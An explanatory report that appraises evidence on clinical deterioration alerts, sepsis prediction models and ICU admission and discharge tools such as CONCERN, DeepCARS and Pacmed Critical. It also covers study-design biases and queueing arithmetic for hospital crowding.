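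### Why a weaker score can accompany fewer deaths

The Epic index ranked fifth of six at Yale, yet the largest study of its use reports a substantial fall in deaths. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital group, describes the study, which *NEJM AI* published in July 2026. The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals before and after the group introduced the alerts. The index updates every 15 minutes, and the software notifies the rapid response team when a patient reaches the highest-risk category.

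Mortality among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the risk-adjusted odds of death were 18% lower. Staff called the rapid response team in 37.5% of stays, up from 25.3%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly, so the extra calls apparently filled few additional intensive-care beds.

The response team could make up for some of the score's weakness. Its members can recognise a false alarm at the bedside, so a poor PPV wastes their time but need not lead to a wrong treatment or a wasted bed. Nearly a quarter of the patients in the highest category had been dying, so even an imperfect ranking can bring experienced staff to many people who need them.

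But the additional visits alone can't easily explain an effect this large. Per 100 high-risk stays, there were about 12 more with a call to the team and 4.5 fewer deaths. If the additional calls accounted for the whole reduction, more than one in three would have had to save a life, or more than one in four using the adjusted reduction of about 3.3 deaths per 100. Very few hospital treatments work that well. The team may also have arrived sooner for patients it would have seen anyway, and the group trained its staff at the same time. RWJBarnabas Health attributes the benefit to the combined changes.

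As in the TriageGO study, other changes between the two periods could explain part of the result. The alerts could also change who counts as high-risk. If they lead nurses to measure vital signs more often, nurses will catch more brief abnormal readings, and patients who are less ill will enter the high-risk group. The death rate in that group would then fall even if the alerts prevented no deaths.

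*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024), a study at Stanford, avoids most of these problems by using a regression-discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. An Epic score of 65 triggered an alert to the patient's nurse and doctor, who were supposed to meet, go through a checklist and consider preventive action. A patient whose score peaks at 64.9 is almost identical to one whose score peaks at 65.1, but only the second triggers an alert. A sudden drop in bad outcomes at 65 is therefore good evidence that the alert and the meeting caused it.

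Among about 950 patients whose highest score was within 7 points of the cut-off, the researchers estimated that the alert reduced the risk of a rapid-response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.8 to 20.1 points. On wards without the alerts, they found no such drop at the cut-off of 65, as one would expect if the alerts were responsible. The result is fragile, however, because the interval included zero when they added patients more than 9 points from the cut-off.

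The estimated reduction in deaths was 0.4 percentage points, with an interval from a reduction of 6.4 to an increase of 5.6. This doesn't contradict the fall in New Jersey, because the study was too small to detect or rule out a change of that size. The estimate also applies only to patients near the cut-off. Those with much higher scores might gain more from an alert, or less if their nurses already know how ill they are.

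The Stanford study counted a call to the rapid response team as a bad outcome that the alert should prevent, while the New Jersey study treated more calls as a sign that the system was working. Both can make sense, because the Stanford meeting might deal with a problem before anyone needs the team. So a change in the number of calls is weak evidence of whether patients are better off.

### Toronto's CHARTwatch

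CHARTwatch, a machine-learning alert system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, received wide news coverage for its effect on deaths. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports a 26% reduction in unanticipated deaths. The study, by Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024), was controlled but not randomised. According to The SGEM (2024), a podcast and website that appraises emergency-medicine research, the study compared general-medicine patients from November 2016 to June 2020 with those from November 2020 to June 2022. Patients on the heart, kidney and lung units, which did not use the tool, were the control group. The researchers excluded palliative patients and those with COVID-19 or influenza.

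HospiMedica's *AI-Based System Reduces Risk of Unexpected Deaths in Hospitalized Patients* reports that non-palliative deaths fell from 2.1% of 9,626 patients in the first period (roughly 200 deaths) to 1.6% of 4,023 in the second (64 deaths). With so few deaths, the raw figures are compatible with anything from almost no reduction to one of about 40%.

The same article reports that the system classed 1,656 patients as high-risk in the first period and 482 in the second, a drop from 17% to 12% of all patients. That drop is proportionally larger than the drop in deaths. The alerts can't easily explain it, because they go off only after a patient is classed as high-risk. The patients in the second period may have been less ill, in which case fewer of them would have died even without CHARTwatch.

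### Two randomised trials of a risk display

Two randomised trials tested whether showing staff a patient's risk helps when staff are not required to act on it. One found a large reduction in deaths and the other found no benefit.

The first tested CONCERN, which predicts deterioration from nurses' behaviour. A nurse who is worried about a patient tends to check on her more often, measure vital signs at unusual times and write extra notes. The model detects these patterns in the record, often before the vital signs look alarming. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, the model makes nurses' instincts visible to the whole team. Doctors and nurses see a green, yellow or red icon on their patient list, which the software updates every hour. The icon doesn't interrupt their work, and the hospitals kept their existing rules on when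 to call for help.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues randomly assigned 74 units at four American hospitals to show the icon or not (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, 2024; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025). Across 60,893 stays, patients in units with the icon had a 36% lower adjusted risk of death, stays about a tenth shorter and slightly less sepsis. They also had a 25% higher risk of an unexpected transfer to intensive care. NEJM Journal Watch gives the raw death rates as 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

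Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than the before-and-after studies, but three details probably exaggerate the effect:

- **Uneven units.** With only 74 units to assign, chance put 12 intensive-care units in the group without the icon and 9 in the group with it. More patients die in intensive care, so the raw rates overstate the difference. The researchers adjusted for this, and the adjusted result implies one fewer death for about every 300 patients.
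- **First events only.** The main analysis counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event. Someone who moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there counted as a transfer. Because transfers were more common with the icon, more deaths may have dropped out of that group's total.
- **Resuscitation orders.** The trial excluded patients whose doctors wrote an order not to resuscitate before any such event. If a red icon prompted conversations about such orders, more dying patients would have left the group with the icon.

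Counting all deaths, whatever came before them, would deal with the last two problems. The shorter stays suggest a real benefit, but a 36% reduction from an icon is more than twice what Kaiser achieved with dedicated nurses, so it needs to be confirmed in another trial.

The second trial, *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026), tested CoMET on an 85-bed heart ward at the University of Virginia. CoMET uses continuous heart and breathing signals from bedside monitors to display how a patient's risk is changing. The researchers randomly assigned 10,422 visits, in clusters, to have the display on or off. Staff received training but did not have to respond to a rising risk.

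The display made no difference to the main outcome, a combination of death, emergency transfer to intensive care, emergency intubation (putting in a breathing tube), cardiac arrest and emergency surgery. Among patients who had one of these events, those whose display was on went longer before it happened, but the difference could be due to chance. The score was informative, since patients whose risk spiked stayed in hospital for an average of 6.8 days, twice as long as the others. Knowing who was at risk apparently did not lead staff to do anything that changed the outcome.

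Staff also, understandably, undermined the randomisation by moving patients between beds. Keim-Malpass and colleagues report that staff moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with displays, and tended to move sicker patients to those beds. The researchers excluded these patients from the analysis from the time they moved. If the sickest patients left the group without displays in this way, that group would look healthier than it was, which could hide a benefit of the display. The moves also suggest that staff valued the display, though the trial gives no evidence that it helped patients. This is a warning for bed managers, because a monitor can influence who gets which bed even if it doesn't improve outcomes.

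The trials differ in too many ways to say why their results conflict. CoMET's patients were on a specialised ward with continuous monitoring, where staff may notice a patient getting worse without help from a model. All of its beds were on one ward, so staff could have applied what they learned from the displays to patients who didn't have one. CONCERN covered many general wards and was almost six times as large. It also showed doctors that nurses were worried, which the doctors might not have known.

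### Whether someone has to respond

A common explanation is that a score helps only if somebody has to act on it. The null result from CoMET fits this explanation, as do Kaiser's programme, which made review compulsory, and the admission predictions in Leiden, which triggered no action and changed little. Escobar also cites a study by Bedoya and colleagues in which an automated version of NEWS did not change deaths or admissions to intensive care. Nurses in that study were frustrated by excessive alerts and largely ignored the score.

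Other evidence conflicts with this. CONCERN did not require a response. An earlier randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues, which Escobar considers more rigorous than his own study, sent real-time alerts to a rapid response team. Patients went home sooner, but deaths and admissions to intensive care did not change. Alerting people whose job is to respond therefore does not guarantee fewer deaths, although that trial was much smaller than Kaiser's study.

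Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, describe the use of DeepCARS, a commercial model that predicts cardiac arrest from four vital signs, at three Korean hospitals with no rapid response team. The hospitals displayed the model's alerts and left the response to ward staff. Across 164,761 admissions, cardiac arrests on the wards were 21% less frequent after the launch than before, and in-hospital deaths were 15% less frequent.

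This was a retrospective before-and-after comparison, and the main analysis did not adjust for calendar year. When the researchers matched patients from the same hospital and year, deaths were still lower, but the reduction in cardiac arrests could have been due to chance. Outcomes after an arrest were less encouraging, with 63 of 102 arrests ending in death or severe brain damage before the launch and 85 of 108 afterwards. That is about 0.9 such arrests per 1,000 admissions in both periods, so the whole fall was in arrests from which patients recovered well. The later patients were somewhat sicker on arrival, which could mask an improvement. Four of the authors work for VUNO, which makes DeepCARS.

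None of these studies compared the same score with and without a required response. A hospital group could test this by showing the score on every ward and randomly choosing which wards must send someone to the bedside after an alert. For now, the evidence for requiring a response comes from comparisons between different scores, hospitals and patients. Requiring one is still a sensible default, because an alert can't help the patient if nobody responds to it.

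### Comparing answered alerts with ignored ones

Some researchers have tried to measure how much responding to alerts helps patients by comparing patients whose alerts staff answered with patients whose alerts staff did not answer. This comparison can make a response appear to save lives even when it has no benefit.

*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the use of DeepCARS at a Korean university hospital in 2023. Staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours in 1,409 of the 2,906 admissions with an alert. Patients had a cardiac arrest on the ward in 1.06% of these 1,409 admissions, compared with 2.07% of the rest, and died in hospital in 1.70%, compared with 2.74% of the rest.

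Imagine 1,000 patients with alerts, of whom 16 will have a cardiac arrest whatever anyone does. Six arrests happen before staff have had time to respond, so those patients go into the unanswered group. Staff then respond to half of the remaining 994, and the other 10 arrests divide evenly:

| | Patients | Arrests | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 497 | 5 | 1.0% |
| Unanswered | 503 | 11 | 2.2% |

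In the invented example, the response did nothing, yet the arrest rate is less than half as high among patients who received it. This is immortal time bias, which arises because patients can enter that group only if they have not had an arrest before the response. The invented rates are very close to the published ones, so the published comparison can't show whether the real response helped.

The survival curves in the paper have a related problem. Park and colleagues measured survival from the response for patients whose alerts were answered, and from the alert for the others. The curves therefore include the dangerous hours just after an alert only for the unanswered group.

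Staffing could also explain part of the difference. The rapid response team worked from 7 am to 6 pm on weekdays, so many unanswered alerts probably came at night or at weekends, when fewer staff were there to notice or treat any problem. Park and colleagues acknowledge that off-hours staffing may have affected the result. Patients whose alerts went unanswered were also two years older on average and had worse scores on admission, although their NEWS was slightly better at the time of the alert. The researchers adjusted for several such differences but had no data on patients' other illnesses. Adjusting for patients' characteristics also cannot correct the bias from grouping them by what happened after the alert.

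The best-known study of a sepsis alert made a similar comparison. Johns Hopkins researchers developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which prompts a clinician to evaluate each patient it flags for possible sepsis. Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes*, studied it at five hospitals. Among sepsis patients flagged before they received antibiotics, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Prompt antibiotics save lives in severe sepsis, so a real benefit is plausible. But clinicians may confirm alerts fastest when the diagnosis is obvious and the department is calm, and both could improve a patient's chances of survival without the software.

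*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina et al., 2024) evaluated COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, by comparing all sepsis patients at two emergency departments before and after nurses began to receive its alerts. Deaths in hospital were 1.9 percentage points lower than expected from the earlier trend, and staff completed the recommended early treatment more often. The comparison included every sepsis patient, whether or not anyone answered the alert, so it avoids immortal time bias. However, other changes between the two periods could have affected the results, and the second period lasted only about five months. These results cannot be assumed to apply to other sepsis alerts, such as Epic's widely used model.

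A randomised roll-out would avoid both problems. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) published a protocol for one in October, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*. In this stepped-wedge trial, several Korean hospitals introduce the alerts for groups of patients in a random order. If the researchers count every eligible patient from the same starting point, whether or not staff answer the alert, the trial can show what the alerts achieve in practice.

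## Choosing who enters and leaves intensive care

An alert can bring a response team to a ward patient, but if she needs intensive care, she also needs a free bed there. Intensive-care units hold less than a tenth of American hospital beds and account for 15 to 40% of hospital costs (Kim, Chan and colleagues, *ICU Admission Control*, 2015). Most run close to full, so whether she gets a bed often depends on whether another patient can leave.

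### How a full unit changes decisions

Kim and colleagues studied 70,133 patients admitted through the emergency departments of 15 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in California. They classed an intensive care unit as busy if its occupancy was above its 95th percentile an hour before the patient left the emergency department. Their counts imply that about 10.5% of patients went straight to intensive care when the unit was not busy, and 4.2% when it was. After adjustment for illness and other factors, a busy unit reduced a patient's chance of admission to intensive care by 53%.

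Doctors seem to change their decisions mainly when only one or two beds are left. When the researchers counted units as busy at lower occupancy, the effect shrank or disappeared. A companion paper on the same patients, *Association Among ICU Congestion, ICU Admission Decision, and Patient Outcomes*, defined a unit as congested when more than 90% of its beds were occupied. A third of patients faced congestion by this definition, and eligible patients were only 9% less likely to be admitted when the unit was congested.

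When intensive care was crowded, admission rates fell not just for borderline patients but at every level of illness, as scored from blood tests. The sickest patients had the largest drop in percentage points. But doctors told the researchers that crowding rarely keeps out a patient who would probably die without intensive care and could clearly be saved by it. Both may be true, because the score leaves out much of what a doctor sees at the bedside.

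The decision also depends on bargaining between the emergency doctor and the intensivist, the specialist who runs the unit. Patients were more likely to be admitted to the unit rather than a ward if they arrived just after other patients had left it. They were less likely to be admitted if they arrived just after a very ill patient had gone in, possibly because they looked less ill by comparison.

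Some patients also leave intensive care sooner when the unit is full. Kim and colleagues found that crowding shortened the stays of patients recovering from planned operations by 12% on average, but they found no such effect among emergency patients. They cite earlier research on heart surgery in which patients who left a crowded unit early came back more often.

### Measuring what a bed is worth

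Comparing the outcomes of intensive-care and ward patients is a misleading way to measure the benefit of intensive care, because doctors send the sickest patients to intensive care. In the Kaiser data, this comparison linked intensive care to more deaths and longer stays, even after adjustment for recorded illness.

Kim and colleagues used crowding in intensive care as a natural experiment, in an approach called instrumental-variable analysis. Suppose two similar patients arrive a day apart, and the first finds a free bed while the second finds the unit full. Luck partly decides which of them gets intensive care, so comparing many such patients gives a fairer estimate of its effect. The method works only if a full unit affects patients solely by changing their chance of admission. Because the unit might be full on days when the wards are also overstretched, the researchers adjusted for how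 crowded each patient's later wards were.

By this method, going straight to intensive care shortened the average hospital stay by 33%, or 1.2 days, and made a later transfer from a ward to intensive care 77% less likely. Returns to hospital within two weeks fell by 32%, but chance could explain that result.

The researchers found no effect on deaths, but their method measures the benefit only for patients whose admission depended on crowding. If the doctors' account is right, the patients with the most to gain got a bed even when the unit was crowded, so intensive care could still have saved some of them.

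### Giving the bed to the patient it helps most

The man with advanced cancer and the woman with pneumonia, described earlier, showed that the patient at highest risk may gain least from intensive care. A second complication is time, because a bed that one patient occupies for ten days could have served several others. Take two more patients with invented risks, who both need the last free bed:

| | Man with liver failure | Woman with severe asthma |
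|---|---|---|
| Risk of death on the ward | 60% | 12% |
| Risk of death in intensive care | 50% | 4% |
| Reduction in risk | 10 points | 8 points |
| Days in the bed | 10 | 2 |
| Reduction per day in the bed | 1 point | 4 points |

A model that ranks patients by risk puts the man far ahead. Ranking by benefit also puts him first, but only narrowly. If patients like the woman keep arriving, five of them could be treated in the bed during the ten days he would need it. Treating them would prevent an average of 0.4 deaths, compared with 0.1 from treating him. If another bed will be free in an hour, the hospital can treat both patients and the comparison hardly matters.

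A sensible rule therefore has to depend on how full the unit is:

admit if the patient's benefit ≥ the value of keeping the bed for a later patient

The benefit needed to justify using a bed is close to zero in a half-empty unit and rises as beds fill up. Kim and colleagues calculated this threshold for each level of occupancy, then simulated a year in a 21-bed unit. Because they had found no effect on deaths, they measured benefit by time in hospital, readmissions and later transfers to intensive care, and worked out the best rule separately for each.

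| Over one simulated year | Doctors' current decisions | Change with one extra bed | Change with best rule using recorded data | Change with best rule also using what doctors notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmissions to hospital | 2,550 | −4 | −27 | −35 |
| Later transfers to intensive care | 763 | −6 | +15 | −39 |
| Total time in hospital, including readmissions | 273 years | −0.4 years | −2.2 years | −9.2 years |

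The rule that used recorded data saved about $1.9 million a year. An extra bed saved $0.4 million and would have cost roughly $0.8 million to run. But the rule cut total time in hospital by less than 1%, and it led to 15 more late transfers than doctors' decisions did. Doctors notice things that are not recorded, such as whether a patient is thinking clearly.

The results in the last column would be the hardest to achieve, because they assume a rule that uses everything doctors notice and gives each observation the right weight. The researchers inferred the value of that knowledge statistically, from the part of doctors' decisions that the recorded data could not explain. Software cannot use those observations unless someone enters them. The result supports using a model to advise an experienced doctor rather than to assign beds by itself.

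### Moving ward patients before they collapse

Hospitals could also use a deterioration score to move ward patients to intensive care early. Patients transferred from a ward in an emergency die more often and stay longer than those admitted directly to intensive care. But each early transfer fills a bed that a sicker patient might soon need.

Hu, Chan and colleagues studied this trade-off at 21 Kaiser hospitals in *An Examination of Early Transfers to the ICU* (manuscript; journal version published in 2018). They used a risk score that predicted the same events as Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor but was updated every six hours rather than every hour. They again used crowding as a natural experiment. They focused on decisions after 10 pm, when fewer doctors are on the wards and a borderline patient is more likely to go to intensive care if there is room. They also matched patients who had similar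 illnesses but needed care when the unit was busy or quiet. At night, a quiet unit raised the chance of a transfer by 86%.

They estimated that early transfer would reduce average mortality from 2.6% to 0.1% and shorten stays by 33 hours. The effect on deaths is too large to believe. It implies that early transfer prevents about 96% of deaths, whereas Kim and colleagues found no reduction with a similar method in the same hospital system. The estimates for separate risk groups also look odd. With early transfer, the estimated risk of death was 2% for patients with a score between 10% and 14%, but 30% for those with higher scores. This jump probably comes from the statistical model, which was fitted to very few high-risk patients.

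Hu and colleagues then simulated a 15-bed intensive care unit. When a very ill patient arrived and every bed was taken, the unit forced out the patient closest to leaving. With no early transfers from the ward, 4.4% of patients died and four or five people a week were forced out. Transferring the two highest-risk groups early reduced deaths by about 5% and forced out hardly any more people. Transferring every ward patient early reduced mortality to 3.4%, but it filled 97% of the beds and forced out almost 19 people a week.

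The simulation used the same implausible death rates and assumed that no patient dies from being forced out early, so more early transfers were almost certain to appear to improve survival. Its findings about crowding are more credible, but they depend heavily on the size of the unit. Even with no early transfers, an 11-bed unit forced out about 15 patients a week.

### Pandemic rules based on the SOFA score

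Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many American states drew up or revised rules for rationing ventilators and intensive-care beds in a shortage. Many used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a score that doctors had relied on for decades to describe how ill a patient is. It gives 0 to 4 points for each of six systems: the lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys, brain and blood clotting. Under the rules, patients with fewer points usually had priority because they were more likely to survive.

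Giving priority to patients with low risk scores can misallocate intensive-care beds, as can giving priority to those at highest risk. A patient with a low score may be likely to survive even on an ordinary ward, in which case an intensive-care bed would help her little.

In data from American hospitals, the SOFA score also overestimated the risk of death for Black patients relative to white patients. A Black patient could therefore have lower priority than a white patient with the same real chance of survival. One likely reason is that the score uses creatinine, a waste product in the blood, to measure kidney function. Long-standing kidney disease is more common among Black Americans, and someone with the disease whose creatinine is usually 2.5 mg/dL gets 2 points before any new illness begins. SOFA does not use machine learning, but a model trained to predict death from similar data could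 repeat the error.

### Pacmed Critical and the decision to leave

Doctors decide every day who can move from intensive care to a ward. A patient who leaves too soon may get worse and have to come back, with a higher risk of death, while one who stays too long may leave someone else without a bed. In August 2022, Amsterdam UMC, a university hospital, began using software called Pacmed Critical to help with this decision, according to NL Times' *Amsterdam hospital to use AI to guide ICU discharges in world's first* (2022). Two of the hospital's intensivists, Paul Elbers and Patrick Thoral, developed it with the Amsterdam company Pacmed.

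The software takes vital signs, test results and details of treatments such as oxygen from the patient's record. For example, it can use the average, highest, lowest and latest blood pressure readings from the past 24 hours. A model made of many decision trees then estimates the probability that the patient will return to intensive care or die within seven days of moving to a ward. Doctors can see how this estimate has changed over time.

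Suppose the 72-year-old woman with pneumonia has spent four days in intensive care and no longer needs a ventilator. The software puts her risk at 14% on Monday and 7% on Tuesday, mostly because she needs less oxygen. The average for patients leaving these units is about 6%. Her doctor might keep her on Monday and move her out on Tuesday, or send her to a step-down unit on Monday. The software sets no threshold for keeping her there, and the doctor makes the decision.

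### How well it works at other hospitals

The model had an AUROC of 0.78 in Amsterdam. De Hond, Kant and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU*, tested it on stored records of 10,052 admissions at Leiden University Medical Center, where 5.7% of patients returned to intensive care or died within a week of discharge. Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, trained separate versions at Amsterdam UMC and at two large teaching hospitals, OLVG in Amsterdam and Maasstad in Rotterdam, and tested each version on the other hospitals' patients.

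| Hospital whose data trained the model | Hospital where researchers tested it | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam UMC | Leiden | 0.72 |
| Leiden, after retraining | Leiden | 0.79 |
| Maasstad | Amsterdam UMC | 0.70 |
| OLVG | Amsterdam UMC | 0.71 |
| Maasstad and OLVG together | Amsterdam UMC | 0.71 |
| Amsterdam UMC | Amsterdam UMC | 0.77 |

In Leiden, the model reached 0.79 on patients from 2018 and 2019 after it was retrained on data from 2011 to 2015. Its predicted risks were poorly calibrated until a further statistical correction fixed them. A new hospital therefore seems to need its own version of the model, retrained on several years of good records.

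Heart-surgery patients explain much of the difficulty. At Amsterdam UMC they follow a strict local routine, and only 2.2% of them returned to intensive care or died within a week of leaving. The OLVG model predicted 8.5% and the Maasstad model 6.0%. Maasstad does no heart surgery, so its model's training data included no such patients. About half of the patients in the Amsterdam UMC unit come from heart surgery, and a doctor who trusted either estimate might have kept some of them there when they could safely leave.

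Routine heart-surgery patients make the Amsterdam model look better at the hard decisions than it is. When Dam and colleagues left them out, the model's AUROC at its own hospital fell from 0.77 to 0.68. Some of the higher score came from telling these patients apart from everyone else, which an intensivist can do without software. One of the model's most influential inputs was whether staff had measured a particular heart enzyme, which probably helped it identify them.

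De Hond and colleagues also calculated the model's net benefit, which subtracts a penalty for false flags from the correct ones. For a threshold *t*,

net benefit = (correct flags ÷ patients) − (false flags ÷ patients) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

At a threshold of 5%, a false flag counts one-nineteenth as much as a correct one. The retrained model's net benefit was 0.035, equivalent to correctly flagging 3.5 of every 100 patients with no false flags. The paper describes this as a net reduction of 3.5 percentage points in readmissions and deaths, but that would be true only if keeping a flagged patient longer always prevented readmission or death, which nobody has shown.

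### Whether it changes stays or readmissions

A tool like this could either free beds or use more of them. If software led doctors in a hypothetical unit with 1,000 discharges a year to keep 150 patients for an extra day, it would use 150 bed-days. Preventing ten readmissions of five days each would save 50. To break even, doctors would have to discharge other patients a total of 100 days earlier.

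Researchers at Amsterdam UMC and Leiden planned a 1,500-patient study to measure the effect by comparing periods when doctors could see the prediction with periods when they couldn't. Syfrah (2022), which reproduces the study's registry entry, gives a planned end date of June 2023 but no results. The researchers planned to compare the model's accuracy with that of the intensivists' own estimates, and to count changed decisions, readmissions, deaths and days in hospital. Doctors would consult the software only after judging a patient ready to leave, so it is better suited to delaying risky discharges than to finding patients who could have left earlier.

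In 2025 Dam and colleagues wrote that prospective studies were still needed to show whether such models help patients. They had no obvious reason to understate the models' benefits, since Amsterdam UMC is entitled to royalties from Pacmed and Dam had worked part-time for the company.

Evidence from a simpler readmission score suggests that it is easier to change doctors' decisions than patients' outcomes. At one hospital, doctors changed their discharge plans in 30% of the cases in which they discussed the score, usually by keeping high-scoring patients longer or sending them somewhere with closer monitoring. The seven-day readmission rate was 6.5% before doctors began using the score and 7.4% afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance.

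### A model that looks for patients who are ready

*Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU* describes a model that predicts when a patient is ready to leave, which is closer to what a crowded unit needs. Physicians agreed with it for 84.5% of patients. Patients whom physicians discharged but the model had not classified as ready had 2.3 times the risk of a bad outcome within 72 hours, though there were so few bad outcomes that the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to 4.9. Depending on the threshold, the model identified patients as ready a median of five to nine hours before they left.

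Those hours are the most a hospital could gain. It would often gain less, because a patient who becomes ready at 3 am still needs a ward bed, a porter and a doctor to hand her over. The model's probabilities also look unreliable. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), was 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.25 a model would score by giving every patient a 50% chance. The model may still rank patients usefully, but doctors should not take its percentages literally.

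### Predicting how long a patient will stay

Other models are designed to predict the length of an intensive-care stay from data from about the first day. This is difficult because most stays are short and a few are very long. Among the 44,837 Dutch patients whom Dam and colleagues studied, 44% stayed less than a day and 10% stayed more than a week. An estimate based on a typical length of stay for each group suggests that the 10% used nearly half of all bed-days, even though the researchers excluded stays of more than 30 days.

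A single predicted length of stay can therefore mislead a bed manager. Suppose a patient has an 80% chance of leaving after one day and a 20% chance of complications that keep her for 11. Her expected stay is three days, though she will stay either one day or 11. It is more useful for the manager to know that her bed has an 80% chance of being free tomorrow. Adding up these chances across the unit gives a forecast of free beds, as the London system does for admissions.

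The length of past stays is also an imperfect guide because it partly depends on how full the hospital was. A crowded unit sends some surgical patients out early, as happened at Kaiser, while a patient who has recovered may stay in intensive care because the wards are full. *Predicting intensive care unit length of stay* compared doctors' predictions with those of commercial software for 555 patients in three Brazilian units, and concluded that the software can complement clinical judgement.

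### How many tools are in live use

Very few of these models have reached working intensive care units. *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,263 studies published between July 2020 and June 2024. Only 25 had tried a model in a clinical setting. Five ran it without showing staff the results, five tested whether it was practical to use, and 15 measured its effectiveness. More than half of the 25 analysed images or video.

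Berkhout and colleagues found 52 studies on predicting length of stay, 37 on predicting resource needs and 27 on predicting readmission. None of these studies was among the 25. But the researchers counted papers rather than products, so their total leaves out Pacmed Critical, which hospitals were already using. They also excluded tools designed for use beyond intensive care, such as ward alerts.

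Pacmed Critical is the only machine-learning tool with a published record of routine use in deciding who leaves intensive care. ICT&Health's *Dutch OLVG hospital starts using AI in the ICU* reports that OLVG and Maasstad were the first of the seven hospitals in the Santeon group with a licence to use it in practice. ICT&Health's *Explainable AI helps doctors assess safe ICU discharge* (2026) says that a project to extend the tool's use across the group began in 2024. Other hospitals may use similar software without publishing anything about it.

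No published account describes a machine-learning tool that chooses which patient gets an intensive-care bed. Deterioration alerts come closest, because they prompt staff to consider transferring a patient, but they don't compare that patient with others who need the same bed. The admission rule from *ICU Admission Control* and the early-transfer policies have run only in simulation.

Other discharge tools are still at the research stage. Researchers in Leiden have built a model that sorts patients into five easily understood risk groups. Patients in one group have a sharp rise in white blood cell count, which can be a sign of infection, during their last 24 hours in the unit, and they are more than three times as likely as the average patient to return. Doctors were not yet using the model in August 2026, according to ICT&Health. The Health Research Authority's *SMARTT Critical Care Pathways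 V1* describes a Bristol project that aims to build a similar tool for the NHS. The project's researchers say about a quarter of NHS intensive-care patients stay in the unit for too long or not long enough. Turan, Baydemir and Kaya (2026) tested general-purpose chatbots on the same discharge decision and found ChatGPT more accurate overall than Gemini, although Gemini had higher specificity.

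## When better predictions shorten waits and free beds

Predictions shorten waits only if they help staff get through the work faster or free a bed sooner. Otherwise, a hospital can predict accurately who is sickest, who will need a bed and who can go home, and still be as crowded as before. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a rough idea of how much a hospital can gain.

### Why a better order rarely shortens the average wait

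Suppose ten patients arrive together and one doctor needs 15 minutes for each. The first patient waits 0 minutes, the second 15 and the last 135. The average wait is 67.5 minutes, whatever order the nurse puts them in. Moving the sickest patient from last place to first cuts her wait by 135 minutes, but each of the other nine waits 15 minutes longer, for a total of 135 minutes.

The average stays the same as long as the doctor is never idle while someone is waiting, nobody gives up and leaves, and the order has nothing to do with how long each patient takes. In practice, the order often does. Suppose instead that five of the patients need 5 minutes each and the other five need 25, so that the doctor has the same 150 minutes of work:

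| Average wait in minutes | Quick patients | Slow patients | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor, random order | 72.5 | 62.5 | 67.5 |
| One doctor, quick patients first | 10 | 75 | 42.5 |
| One doctor, slow patients first | 135 | 50 | 92.5 |
| Two doctors sharing one queue, slow patients first | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Two doctors, one for each group | 10 | 50 | 30 |

Treating the quickest cases first cuts the average wait by more than a third. But the patients who take longest to treat are often the sickest, and a nurse who rightly puts them first raises the average to 92.5 minutes. A good triage tool could therefore lengthen the average wait, so the wait for urgent patients is a better measure of how well it works.

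The fast track in the last row has the lowest average in the table, but the slow patients wait 50 minutes instead of the 20 they would wait if both doctors saw them first. A fast track helps everybody only if it uses staff or space that the sicker patients do not need, such as a nurse practitioner who treats minor injuries in a room with chairs.

Hospitals can also shorten the total time by starting work earlier. Suppose a patient waits 45 minutes for a doctor, who orders a blood test that takes an hour. She has her result about 105 minutes after arriving. If a nurse takes the blood on arrival, she has it after about 60 minutes, because the test runs while she waits for the doctor. Requesting a ward bed at triage saves time in the same way if a bed is free. Predictions can help staff identify the patients who will probably need the test or the bed.

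### Turning minutes into beds

A simple rule called Little's law, after the operations researcher John Little, connects waiting times to crowding:

average number of patients present = arrivals per hour × average hours each patient stays

By Little's law, if six patients an hour come to a department and stay for an average of five hours, it holds 30 patients on average. The law holds for any order of treatment and any mix of long and short stays, as long as the averages cover a long period and the number of patients doesn't keep growing. A department can therefore become less crowded only if fewer people come or they stay for less time.

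Little's law can also be used to convert time saved into space freed. The saving of 15.6 minutes per visit attributed to TriageGO in Connecticut, over about 507 visits a day, would mean an average of between five and six fewer patients present across three departments. If 30 admitted patients a day each wait four hours in the emergency department for an inpatient bed, they occupy an average of five places there. Shortening ward stays can free more beds because those stays last days. A hospital that admits 40 patients a day and shortens the average stay by half a day frees an average of 20 beds.

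### How often a ten-bed intensive-care unit is full

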